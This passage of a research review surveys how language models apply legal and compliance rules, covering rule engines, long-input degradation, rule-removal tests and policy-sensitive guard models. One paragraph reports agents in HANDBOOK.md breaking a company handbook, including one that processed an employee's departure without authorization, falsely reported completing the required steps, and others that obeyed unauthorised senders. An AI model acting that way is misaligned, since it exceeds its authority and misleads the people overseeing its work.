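Simpson and colleagues also tested their approach on 949 cases from nine LegalBench tasks written by other people. This test is more informative because a language model had to write the rules from the task descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read the facts of each case and answered the individual questions, such as whether someone made a statement out of court, and the engine combined the answers. The competing models received LegalBench's standard prompts and gave a verdict directly.

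The engine got 94.8% right, compared with 92.6% for Opus 4.7, 91.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 62.7% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's low score mostly reflects the prompt. On classification tasks, the standard prompt with worked examples made it answer "yes" almost regardless of the question. On one of these tasks, removing the examples raised its score from 54% to 93%, while the engine scored 97%. Simpson and colleagues warn against treating the low scores as a measure of what GPT-5.4 can do.

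They had chosen three of the nine tasks because the rules have several parts, which suits the engine, and picked the other six at random. The engine's lead over the two Claude models was much larger on the chosen tasks, while its lead over GPT-5.4 came almost entirely from the random ones:

| | Cases | Engine | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chosen tasks | 99 | 97% | 89% | 76% | 90% |
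| Six random tasks | 850 | 95% | 93% | 94% | 60% |

On the random tasks, the engine's lead over the two Claude models is small enough to be due to chance. On the chosen tasks, its developers had also seen the test cases while improving the rules, so its score there is less reliable.

Even where the engine did much better, it is unclear whether the solver caused the improvement. The engine's version of a task breaks the decision into separate questions, and its developers could add expert guidance on how to answer them. Both might also have helped a model that combined the answers itself. The benefit also depended on which model read the facts. On hearsay questions, the engine added 14 points to Sonnet 4.6's score but only 3 to Opus 4.7's. To isolate the solver's contribution, a test would have to give the same questions and guidance to a model that also makes the final decision. Combining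 a few findings with "and" takes little skill, so such a test would be particularly useful on nested exceptions.

### Code that a model writes and another model applies

Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, tested more of the process. Their system also turns rules into a program, but no person corrects the translation, and a language model has to work out the facts from a description of the case. It works in four stages:

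1. GPT-5 translates each provision into code with three parts: when the provision applies, what counts as compliance, and what effect it has on other provisions. An exception can use the third part to switch off a duty in another article.
2. A checking prompt scores the code on five criteria, such as whether it covers the exceptions and whether it runs. GPT-5 then revises it, normally for up to ten rounds.
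3. The code comes with a checklist of yes/no questions. For each case, a model rewrites every question as four more specific ones about who acted, what they did, when and where.
4. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers these questions with true, false or unknown, and the program works out which articles the case violates.

The questions about time are meant to catch missed deadlines. In one Korean case, an agency gave 170 million facial images to contractors in June 2020 but did not publish the details until October 2021. The law requires that people can look up such details at any time. A language model that judged the case directly classed the agency as compliant because it had published the information. Code-as-Auditor checked whether the information had been available in June 2020 and found the violation. In another case, an organisation told people about a data breach soon after the end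 of its investigation. GPT-5 measured the delay from that point, but the duty to tell people without delay had begun four months earlier, when the police first reported the breach.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on the EU's AI Act and data protection regulation (GDPR), and on Korea's privacy law. The Korean cases are GPT-5 summaries of 406 real decisions by the country's privacy regulator. The table compares Code-as-Auditor with Qwen2.5-7B judging the cases directly, and with the best of four other methods that turn rules into a formal structure. All figures are percentages.

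| Law | Direct: recall | Direct: F1 | Best other method: F1 | Code-as-Auditor: recall | Code-as-Auditor: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 96.0 | 46.0 | 87.6 | 84.5 | 90.7 |
| GDPR | 72.8 | 43.5 | 57.8 | 74.7 | 61.2 |
| Korean privacy law | 87.5 | 29.4 | 43.0 | 80.0 | 55.3 |

The small model found most violations by itself, but it also flagged many false ones. On the Korean cases, precision calculated from recall and F1 was about 18% for the direct method and 42% for Code-as-Auditor, so more than half of the violations Code-as-Auditor reported were still wrong. The program applies its own conditions without error, so the mistakes must come from the translation, the answers about the facts, or the reference answers. These results give a better idea of what such a system can do than a perfect score on rules that people prepared in advance.

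The large gains over direct judgment also come from an uneven comparison. GPT-5 wrote the code, while a much weaker model from 2024 judged the cases directly. When Kim and colleagues compared their system with stronger models on two other tasks, the lead almost disappeared. Code-as-Auditor got 92.0% right on a US telemarketing rule, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5, and 82.7% right on questions about US tax law, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Differences this small are within the variation between runs. The approach may therefore be most useful for letting a small model apply rules that a better one has translated into code. On the Korean law, even a model with half a billion parameters reached an F1 of 42.5 with the code, compared with 29.4 for the larger model that judged directly.

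The checking rounds were essential mainly because they made the code run. Without them, the programs contained syntax errors and the system scored zero on all three laws. With 14 rounds instead of 10, F1 fell by 1.5 points on the AI Act, 12.7 on the GDPR and 16.3 on the Korean law. Kim and colleagues believe that the extra rounds made the code too rigid to fit real cases. They acknowledge that the check cannot establish whether the code has the same meaning as the law. A program that leaves out an exception will still run and return verdicts that ignore it.

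## Long inputs when the evidence has already been found

A language model that judges cases directly may reach worse verdicts as the text gets longer, even if it can still find and quote every clause that matters. A program, by contrast, applies its conditions the same way however long the law behind them is. If the model's verdicts do get worse, length would widen the gap between clause retrieval and compliance judgment. POLIS-Bench couldn't show such an effect because it splits long policies into segments.

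### Finding a sentence by its wording

Suppose someone adds 200 pages of unrelated clauses to the document with the invented breach rule. A model can find the sentence about reporting incidents by looking for words from the question, such as "report" and "incident". A verdict also depends on the scope limit on page one and the definition of "incident", and these passages may share no words with a case about a copied database. The model has to connect them to the facts and then calculate with them.

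The attention mechanism offers a possible reason why matching words help. When a model reads a question, attention divides a fixed total among all the tokens before it. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share that goes to the evidence as

a = e^s / (e^s + the sum of e^(s_j) over all other tokens),

where s is the evidence's score and s_j the score of another token. Suppose that all the filler scores zero. Evidence with a score of 10 then gets 99% of the attention among 300 filler tokens and still 42% among 30,000. With a score of 5, its share falls from 33% to 0.5%. Real models combine many such calculations, but a passage that closely matches the question should survive a long input better than one with a looser connection.

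The best-known test of long inputs rewards close matches. The tester hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asks the model to find it. *SCOUT* (2026) describes models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as near-perfect on this task, and Chroma's *Context Rot* warns that such scores have led people to assume that models handle all long-input tasks equally well.

*Beyond Reward Engineering* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple test as largely saturated but notes that models still rely heavily on matching words. Its training tasks follow newer tests that remove this shortcut. In one, the text states that Alice loves the texture of salmon, and the question is who enjoys eating fish. In another, the model has to return, say, the fourth of many similar conversations on a topic. A third scatters the conditions of a mathematics problem over at least five fragments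 of a story, so the model has to collect them and then calculate.

Even finding the evidence becomes hard when the irrelevant text resembles it. In *Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2026), the irrelevant sentences look like the relevant ones, and retrieval was already failing at 128 sentences. A long contract is probably closer to this than to a test that hides one fact in unrelated prose, because most of its clauses use the same vocabulary.

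### The same problems with 30,000 extra tokens

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether models that can find all the evidence in a long text use it as well as they would in a short one. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays between the two. They kept the evidence in one piece at the start because models find text there most easily.

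The problems came from four tasks: adding three numbers from a list of 50, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions on general subjects (from the MMLU test), and writing short programs. In separate runs, the models had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and any deviation counted as a failure.

Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it. Yet its accuracy on all 1,000 fell from 63.2% without the filler to 39.0% with it. The 30 problems it failed to recite can't explain a net loss of 242 correct answers. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model's margin over chance fell from 38.2 percentage points to 14.

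Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting. They replaced the essays with blank space, and in another version moved all the blank space in front of the evidence, so that the question followed the evidence directly. Finally, they masked the filler, which means that the model couldn't attend to it at all, although the question kept its distant position. These are the changes for Llama-3.1-8B at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points:

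| Task | Accuracy without filler | Recitation, essays | Accuracy, essays | Accuracy, blank space between | Accuracy, blank space in front | Accuracy, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 96% | −17 | −85 | −48 | −20 | −50 |
| School mathematics | 88% | −10 | −12 | −7 | −7 | −20 |
| General questions | 63% | 0 | −24 | −20 | −19 | −21 |
| Code | 57% | −11 | −48 | −32 | −18 | −50 |

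The phrase "perfect retrieval" fits only the general questions well. In school mathematics, recitation fell almost as much as accuracy, so that row is weak evidence of a loss separate from retrieval. The evidence is clearer for Mistral-7B, the other model that Du and colleagues examined in detail. With the essays in place, its accuracy at adding numbers fell from 68% to 2%, though it still recited 99% of the problems perfectly.

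Reciting a text on request also differs from consulting it while answering. For the general questions, the model had to reply with only the number of the correct option, so it could not write out the evidence or its reasoning first. A model that writes out its findings before giving a verdict might lose less accuracy.

The stronger models of the time lost much less. Du and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude model using only blank space as padding, and didn't measure their recitation. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, 3 on code, 1 on the general questions and none on adding numbers. Gemini lost 4 points on the general questions and 2 on code, but gained 6 on school mathematics.

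Claude's accuracy on the general questions fell from 82% to about 15%. That is well below chance, so it probably often failed to answer in the required form, rather than judging the options worse. On school mathematics and code, it lost only about 5 or 6 points.

### Whether length itself does the damage

Liu disputes the conclusion that length alone is harmful. The objection concerns the two conditions that were meant to remove distraction. Masking leaves a gap in the positions of the tokens that models never meet in training, and blank space can be harmful in its own right. On the general questions, with about 4,000 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored as follows:

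| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| The same text, masked | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

If larger models react in the same way, the masked and blank conditions exaggerate the effect of length. But this objection doesn't apply to the essay condition, in which the models read ordinary text and their performance fell the most. The essays may have distracted the models, so these drops don't prove that length alone caused them. Still, they show that a model can recite its evidence and answer much worse, which is what matters for a verdict based on a long contract.

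Liu's main experiment tested retrieval. The model had to return a code from a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed at 96% or more with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, but fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler was made of similar sentences. Liu concludes that competing statements cause the drop, rather than length.

The drop is partly due to the design. Some of the added sentences, about 50 in the longest texts, gave the river a different code, and nothing indicated which code was right. When the other sentences had the same form as the evidence but didn't contradict it, all five models stayed at least 97% accurate in texts of up to about 2,000 tokens. The models have at most 3 billion parameters, and Liu leaves open whether length affects reasoning.

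### Reciting before solving

If a long input impairs a model's answer but not its ability to recite the relevant text, the model can recite that text first and then answer. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant text, then gave it a new, short prompt containing only that text and the question. On school mathematics problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without any filler, so part of the gain is unrelated to input length.

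The gains for GPT-4o were small. On questions about a collection of documents, the largest was 4 points, at 32,000 tokens. If the method worked by removing the harm of length, it should help most with the longest inputs, but on these questions it added about 2 points at both 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. Copying the right documents may also have become harder as their number grew.

For compliance cases, the model has to recite every governing clause, because the second prompt contains nothing else from the document. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate retrieval.

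In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) tested a remedy that keeps the full document in the model's context. They inserted a paragraph about a risk, such as a limit on debt in a loan agreement, into the financial reports of 12 US companies. They then measured how much the paragraph raised the model's probability of recommending a sale, compared with neutral text in the same place. They kept the other information about the company the same while increasing the unrelated text from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens.

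In the shortest reports, the paragraph raised the probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points. Somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, its effect became too small to distinguish from that of neutral text. At 128,000 tokens, the model still answered direct questions about the risk correctly for all 12 companies. A stronger model lost about half the effect, and the largest open model still showed an effect of 3.4 points at full length.

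A structured summary of the relevant facts, placed directly before the decision with the report still available, raised the effect to 8.5 points at 128,000 tokens. Longer reasoning did not restore the effect, and repeating the paragraph word for word near the decision did little. A workflow that summarized the report in chunks removed the effect even at 2,000 tokens, because its notes left out the risk.

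This is the clearest demonstration that a model can find a fact in a long document without using it, but an investment recommendation has no reference answer, so 3.2 points may have been the right response to the risk and 8.5 points an overreaction. A legal threshold would give a clearer test, since there is a definite answer to whether a report made after 73 hours breaks a 72-hour limit.

### Newer models

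There appears to be no published rerun of Du and colleagues' full experiment on the strongest current models. The nearest retest with newer ones is by Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, who put a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays in front of difficult problems. The problem itself came last and in one piece, so the models had nothing to search for. These are the results for 400 olympiad mathematics problems:

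| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |

Some newer models still lose a lot of accuracy, while others lose little or none. On the hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.6% both times.

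The shorter reasoning suggests that reduced checking is a cause. Rodionov and colleagues examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning on easier mathematics problems and found that filler shortened the part before the first candidate answer by 12% and the part after it, where the model checks its answer, by 36%. To test this, they cut the last 64 tokens from pieces of reasoning and let the model continue with different amounts of filler in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without filler and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of filler.

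This could matter for rules with exceptions. A model may first classify a company as non-compliant because it reported after 73 hours, and correct that answer only when it rechecks the case and finds that encryption removed the duty to report. If long documents make rechecking less likely, they would leave more of these errors uncorrected. Rodionov and colleagues didn't test legal rules, so this link is a guess.

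Length also matters more when the evidence is spread out. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They measured dispersion as the share of irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. A duty on page one with an exception on the last page would have a dispersion close to 1, and two neighbouring clauses would be close to 0. As texts got longer, the models' scores fell sharply on questions with dispersed evidence but stayed fairly stable when the evidence was in one place. This held for all four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

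The number of dependent reasoning steps mattered about as much as length. Within a task, the expected score was 1.6 points lower at the upper quartile of steps than at the lower quartile, and the same comparison for length gave a difference of 1.7 points. These differences are small and correlational. The models also had to find the evidence themselves, so some of their failures on dispersed evidence were probably retrieval failures.

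*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) separates length from the number of steps by using the same text for short and long proofs. Longer text and more steps lowered accuracy by comparable amounts. Even on questions with a proof depth of zero, the lowest in the test, accuracy fell from 99% with about 130 tokens of text to 86% with about 2,600. This counts against the idea that longer inputs impair only complex judgment.

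Strong models can handle long inputs if the task is easy enough. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several of the tested models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on texts of about 128,000 tokens, and scores collapsed only when the tasks became harder. In VELD-QA, a few irrelevant pages lowered the newest models' scores by only two to four points.

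### Copying errors after reasoning

Reasoning can also interfere with retrieval. *RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) gave models a long list of numbered entries, each containing a random string of characters. The prompt either stated the number of the entry to look up or gave a mathematics problem whose answer was that number. The models usually solved the problem but then often returned the wrong string.

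To find out why, Whitecross and Rahimi took cases with a correct solution and interrupted the model when it was about to look up the entry. They supplied the right number and the exact beginning of the entry, so that the model only had to copy the rest. The table shows average accuracy for lists of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, in percent:

| Model | Number given in the prompt | Number worked out first | Worked out first, start of entry supplied |
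|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 33.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 72.9 | 53.4 | 52.5 |

Most of the loss remained even with this help, so the models were failing to copy as well as losing track of what to look up. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that it needed entry 2880 but invented a value, and it gave the same value after the researchers supplied the start of the entry. Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the text a model produces while reasoning distracts it from the original text.

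A compliance case can require the same sequence. A model might first work out which class of licence a company holds and then look up the reporting deadline for that class. If it retrieves 72 hours when the table lists 48, the verdict may be wrong even though the reasoning was sound. The experiment probably overstates this risk, because a random string gives no clue to what comes next and all the models tested had only 7 to 8 billion parameters.

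As a remedy, they train a model to mark where it needs to quote. Between these marks, the model can only produce text that continues an exact passage from the prompt or from its own earlier output. The quotation is therefore always accurate, though it may not be relevant. On a task that requires solving a problem and then looking up an entry in a list, Qwen2.5-7B improved with this training from 23.0% to 97.6% for shorter lists and from 7.5% to 86.3% for longer ones.

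Better copying did little to improve answers to questions about long documents. On HELMET, a collection of long-input tests, the same model's score for recalling facts rose from 58.8 to 96.2, but its score for answering these questions rose only from 33.2 to 35.5. The trained version of Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.5 points on them. Whitecross and Rahimi conclude that the remaining difficulty with these questions is less in finding the evidence than in composing an answer from it.

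### Tests on legal and policy questions

None of these experiments used compliance cases, and Du and colleagues tested mostly 2024 models on mathematics, general questions and code. Nobody appears to have published a test that uses documents as long as real contracts or rulebooks and varies only their length while keeping the legal or policy verdicts fixed. RGDT-Bench presents the same cases with longer excerpts, but this also changes where the relevant passages are.

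The closest attempt is Lou and Shin's *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). They surrounded each of 100 multiple-choice law exam questions with descriptions of beautiful scenery, either 10 or 30 sentences on each side. In another version, they inserted two such sentences between every sentence of the question and between the answer options. The accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. But even the longer padding is only about two pages, and it lengthens the question rather than the law. Lou and Shin also removed all line breaks, which may have made the answer options harder to tell apart.

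Other studies use different cases at each length, so they can't isolate the effect of length. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) sorts 93 confidentiality agreements into three groups by length and treats the comparison as descriptive, since longer agreements may also be more complicated. *AdaGuard* (2026) tests models that check whether messages break a policy written by the user. With 51 to 100 rules in the policy, its 8-billion-parameter model judged 88% of cases correctly and named exactly the right set of broken rules in 77%. This result shows that a small model trained for the task can handle a fairly long list of rules.

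In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), AI agents carry out office tasks under a long company handbook. Agents that broke the rules had often found the handbook, quoted it and cited the sections they believed they were following. One agent, running on GPT-5.5, processed an employee's departure without authorization and then reported that it had completed the required steps. The handbook's length may have contributed, but some failures happened more directly because an agent obeyed a message from someone who had no authority under the handbook to give the instruction.

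## Verdicts that stay the same when the rule is removed

Agents that quoted their handbook and then broke its rules had evidently found the rules but not applied them. Even when a prompt contains only one rule and one case, a model may base its verdict on the case alone, and a correct answer won't reveal that. Researchers can check by removing the rule and seeing whether the verdict changes.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, did this with five models. Each prompt contained a rule, a description of a case and the question of whether the case complied with the rule. The models had to reply "compliant" or "non-compliant". Sadhu and colleagues then left the case as it was and changed the rule in three ways:

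- Deletion: the prompt no longer contains a rule.
- Swap: a rule from another field replaces the original, such as a cryptocurrency rule in a case about health records.
- Negation: "must" becomes "must not", and "shall" becomes "shall not".

The cases come from 20 domains, including the GDPR, anti-money-laundering law and GitHub's policies. Sadhu and colleagues drew up to 200 cases from each, half of them violations where possible, for a total of 3,946. The rule could be negated in only about 1,060 of these, because most of the rules contain neither "must" nor "shall".

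Four of the models are general-purpose. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, is a guard model (a classifier that screens messages for harmful content). All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it | Verdicts changed by deletion | By swap | By negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9 | 91.4 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9 | 87.5 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
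| Mistral-7B | 90.3 | 91.6 | 7.6 | 10.3 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3 | 90.7 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.1 | 50.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| All five | | | 5.3 | 8.2 | 7.0 |

The general-purpose models stayed within four points of their original accuracy without the rule, and two improved slightly. Removing the rule changed about 300 of Mistral-7B's verdicts. It made 120 correct verdicts wrong, so it must have corrected most of the others.

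Llama Guard 3 is different because its verdicts had little room to change. It called 98.5% of the cases compliant with the original rule in place. Its makers trained it on 14 fixed categories of harmful content, and Sadhu and colleagues put the legal rule where those categories normally go. Its score therefore reflects this mismatch more than the abilities of guard models in general.

### What a careful reader would do

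Sadhu and colleagues compare these rates with about 50%, the rate expected if a general-purpose model's new verdict were unrelated to its old one. How often the verdict should have changed is a more informative benchmark.

When the rule is deleted, no verdict is right because there is nothing to comply with, though a model that has to answer in one word may sensibly guess which rule the question is about. Keeping the same verdict is harder to justify when the rule is swapped for one from an unrelated field. A hospital can hardly violate a cryptocurrency rule by mishandling health records, so a careful reader would call nearly all of the swapped cases compliant. That would change about half of the verdicts, but the general-purpose models changed only about 10%. Llama-3.1-8B still gave the original reference answer in 89% of the swapped cases.

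Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the low sensitivity may reflect missing text, since the prompts contained only the first 300 characters of each rule. If the deciding clause came later, the prompt left it out, and changing a "must" to "must not" beyond the cut would not have changed the prompt.

The one-word format also left the models no room to reason. When Sadhu and colleagues supplied the full rule and asked the models to quote the most relevant clause first, accuracy hardly changed on the cases where Llama-3.3-70B had ignored every change to the rule. The only clear change was a 2.8-point drop for Qwen2.5-7B. But there was little room for improvement, since the two Llama models were already right in about 92% of these cases.

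Removing the rule changed Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts more often on other material, in 25.5% of trials on two LegalBench tasks and 31.8% on ContractNLI, compared with 8.1% here. On the LegalBench tasks it scored no better than guessing, so many of the changes may be guesses too. On ContractNLI, the rule was the statement to be checked, so deleting it removed the question itself, and the verdict should depend heavily on it.

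### Facts that give the answer away

The cases come from *OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 106,009 cases for 12,985 rules from 74 regulations and policies. For each rule, an AI search agent looked for eight to ten real incidents, described each one, and labelled it as complying with or violating the rule.

One of the rules concerns financial intelligence units, the national agencies that collect reports of suspicious payments. It calls for time limits when one unit asks another for information. In the matching case, the Dutch bank ING took up to 90 days to answer requests from the Spanish and Belgian units. According to the case description, this exceeded standard time limits and affected investigations into drug money.

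A model can call this a violation without the rule, because the description already says that ING was too slow. The rule wouldn't settle the question, since it gives no number of days. A model that read the rule closely might even be marked wrong, because the rule is about exchanges between agencies and ING is a bank, but the reference answer is "violates".

Descriptions of compliant cases can also hint at the verdict, even though Hu and colleagues told the search agent to use neutral words and put the outcome in a separate field. One describes an EU border surveillance project and mentions strict ethical guidelines that kept it clear of the prohibited use. People also rated how relevant the rules were to a sample of 2,220 cases, with an average score of 92%, but that check did not cover whether the labels were right.

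The same team's earlier paper, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), measured how well a case's wording alone predicts the verdict. A simple program that weighs only which words occur, without seeing the rule, reached an AUROC of 0.93 on these cases, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With the rule included, it did slightly worse, at 0.90. The paper concludes that four of the seven public benchmarks it examined cannot show whether a model uses the rule, because they are too easy for such a program.

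A model can reach 90% accuracy on cases like these without comparing a number with a limit or checking an exception, so that score is weak evidence that it can apply boundary conditions.

### The few cases where the rule mattered

If the facts usually give the answer away, ignoring the rule does no harm in most cases, and the real test is what happens in the others. For each model, Sadhu and colleagues picked out the cases it had judged correctly with the rule and wrongly without it. They then checked how often the other two changes altered the verdict:

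| Model | Cases | Changed by swap | Cases with "must" or "shall" | Changed by negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 132 | 78% | 42 | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 187 | 73% | 53 | 38% |
| Mistral-7B | 120 | 75% | 36 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 74% | 31 | 52% |

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that models follow the rule closely in cases where it matters. The swaps are weak evidence for this, because a swap also removes the original rule. In these cases, by definition, removing the rule changed the verdict, so a swap would probably change it too, even if the replacement had no effect.

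Negating a rule is a better test because it keeps the rule's subject and reverses what it demands. The negations changed only a third to a half of the verdicts, no more than Sadhu and colleagues would expect if the new verdicts were unrelated to the old ones. These models' verdicts may have depended on having a rule on the right subject, but not on what the rule required. The samples are small, though, and negating one word doesn't always reverse the right answer, especially if a rule contains several duties.

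Only six cases were on all four models' lists, so whether a case "needs" its rule in this sense depends mostly on the model. For some cases on each list, the model's verdict was probably so close that any change to the prompt could have reversed it.

### Exceptions and internal activity

Sadhu and colleagues found no link between the density of exceptions in a domain's rules and the share of verdicts that changed when the rule was removed. Across the 20 domains, the rank correlation was 0.041, where 0 means no relationship, so boundary conditions do not seem to explain when models use a rule. The only feature with a significant correlation was how deeply the rules' sentences are nested grammatically (0.570). Verdicts changed more often in domains with more deeply nested sentences.

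This counts against the simple explanation that exceptions make models lose track of the rule. But with only 20 domains, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.5. Drafters also tend to put exceptions at the end of a rule, where the 300-character limit would cut them off. And a domain can have many exceptions even if none of its sampled cases depends on one.

Sadhu and colleagues also examined the activations of the four general-purpose models, which are the lists of numbers a model computes for each token as it reads a prompt. The researchers averaged the activations separately for compliant cases and violations, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then scored each case by how far along this direction it lies. Changing the rule moved the score by 13% to 23% of its usual size, depending on the model.

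They take this to mean that the rule has a limited effect on the signal that predicts the verdict. The percentages are hard to interpret, because the usual size of the score includes whatever compliant cases and violations have in common. A 17% shift could therefore be a small or a large part of the distance between the two groups. The rule may also influence the verdict through activations that this score doesn't capture.

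### A case that turns on the limit

The earlier paper also includes a test that can't be answered from the facts alone. It has 200 sets of four cases, and each set combines two rules with two scenarios. In one set, under the first rule, a bank may run lighter checks on dormant accounts with a balance below a limit that depends on the type of account. The second rule swaps the limits for the two account types.

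| Rule | Retail account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail below $1,000, institutional below $5,000 | non-compliant | compliant |
| Retail below $5,000, institutional below $1,000 | compliant | non-compliant |

To get all four right, a model has to read the account type, find its limit and compare that limit with $2,500. Each scenario is compliant under one rule and non-compliant under the other, so a model that ignores the rule gets at most two of the four right. The word-counting program scored exactly at chance on these cases.

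When Llama-3.1-8B had to answer in one word, it got none of the sets completely right, although random guessing would get one in 16. When it could reason step by step, it got 74% of the sets right, in a sample of 40. *Verdict Without the Rule* also required one-word answers in its main experiment, so it may understate how well the models it tested use a rule when they can reason first.

### Tests with a known right answer

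Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, gave guard models a list of rules and a conversation that violated one or more of them, then deleted only the violated rules. This changed the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of these cases, or 82% with its thinking mode on. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply custom policies, switched in only 36%.

Li and colleagues built their own guard model, also called LPG, to tie each verdict to a specific rule. In the earlier paper by Sadhu's team, LPG correctly named the position of the violated rule 91% to 95% of the time. But when the researchers replaced that rule with a permissive version that made the same case compliant, LPG changed its verdict in only 7% of cases. This is unusually clear evidence that a model can find a rule without applying it correctly, although LPG is a small model that answers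 without writing out its reasoning.

Newer models respond much more strongly when a policy changes. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had five models judge whether the actions of AI agents were safe, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed. GPT-5.6 Sol changed 59% of its verdicts, all from "unsafe" to "safe", which is the right direction for a more lenient policy. The researchers deliberately included many cases on which human annotators disagreed, and a policy's strictness matters most in such cases.

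They also measured how often verdicts change when they shouldn't. Rerunning the same prompt changed between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdicts, depending on the model. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy without altering its meaning changed another 6% to 9% for three of the smaller models, but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are about as high as those in *Verdict Without the Rule*. That paper doesn't report how often verdicts change when the same prompt is rerun. If any do, even fewer of the changes it reports were responses to the rule.

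A model can respond to a policy and still apply it incorrectly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations, each judged under three policies of about 20 rules. The first policy has independent rules, the second adds exceptions and extra conditions, and the third rewrites the second in invented terminology. The models had to list exactly the rules that the chatbot had violated. GPT-5.5, the best model, did so in 54.0% of cases under the first policy, 35.3% under the second and 12.9% under the third.

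In one conversation, a chatbot breaks a rule by advising a user on collecting someone's social media posts without saying that this isn't legal advice. Under the second policy, an exception for urgent deadlines waives that rule but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop until lawyers approve. The chatbot doesn't do that either, so it violates the exception's requirement instead. The second policy also has more rules to get wrong, so the drop from 54% to 35% isn't purely an effect of exceptions.

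### How to build a fair pair

A fair test of boundary conditions needs cases that differ in one decisive fact or clause. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed that experts make small edits to test questions that change the right answer. *SameFact* (2026) used 300 pairs of safe and unsafe actions that are identical except for one fact. *AdaT²* (2026) tests whether a chatbot behaves correctly on both sides of each condition in a policy. For example, a bank's chatbot may have to handle a request to raise a card's cash limit differently if it has already raised the limit in the past 24 hours.

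*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines edits that should change a legal outcome, such as a different amount or a claim of self-defence, with edits that should not, such as a paraphrase or a change to the defendant's gender. Both kinds are necessary, because with only the first kind, a model that changed its verdict after every edit would look perfect. But the paper's measure for the first kind counts any change of verdict, so a model can score by moving from one wrong answer to another. Checking each verdict against its own reference answer is safer.

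The invented breach rule can serve as an example. The first step is to choose a condition and make sure that it decides the case. For the number of customers to matter, the report has to be late and the data unencrypted. The next step is to change one thing at a time:

| Version | Customers | Hours to report | Wording of the threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 73 | "500 or more" | non-compliant |
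| One fact changed | 499 | 73 | "500 or more" | compliant |
| One clause changed | 500 | 73 | "more than 500" | compliant |
| Irrelevant change (company's name) | 500 | 73 | "500 or more" | non-compliant |

The description should state the 73 hours without calling the report late. A model should get credit only if it judges all four versions correctly, since one that always answered "non-compliant" would be right about two of them. Running the original twice shows how much the verdicts vary when nothing has changed. Other sets need thresholds that make the larger number the compliant one, so that a program that sees only the text of the case, or only that of the rule, does no better than chance across many sets.

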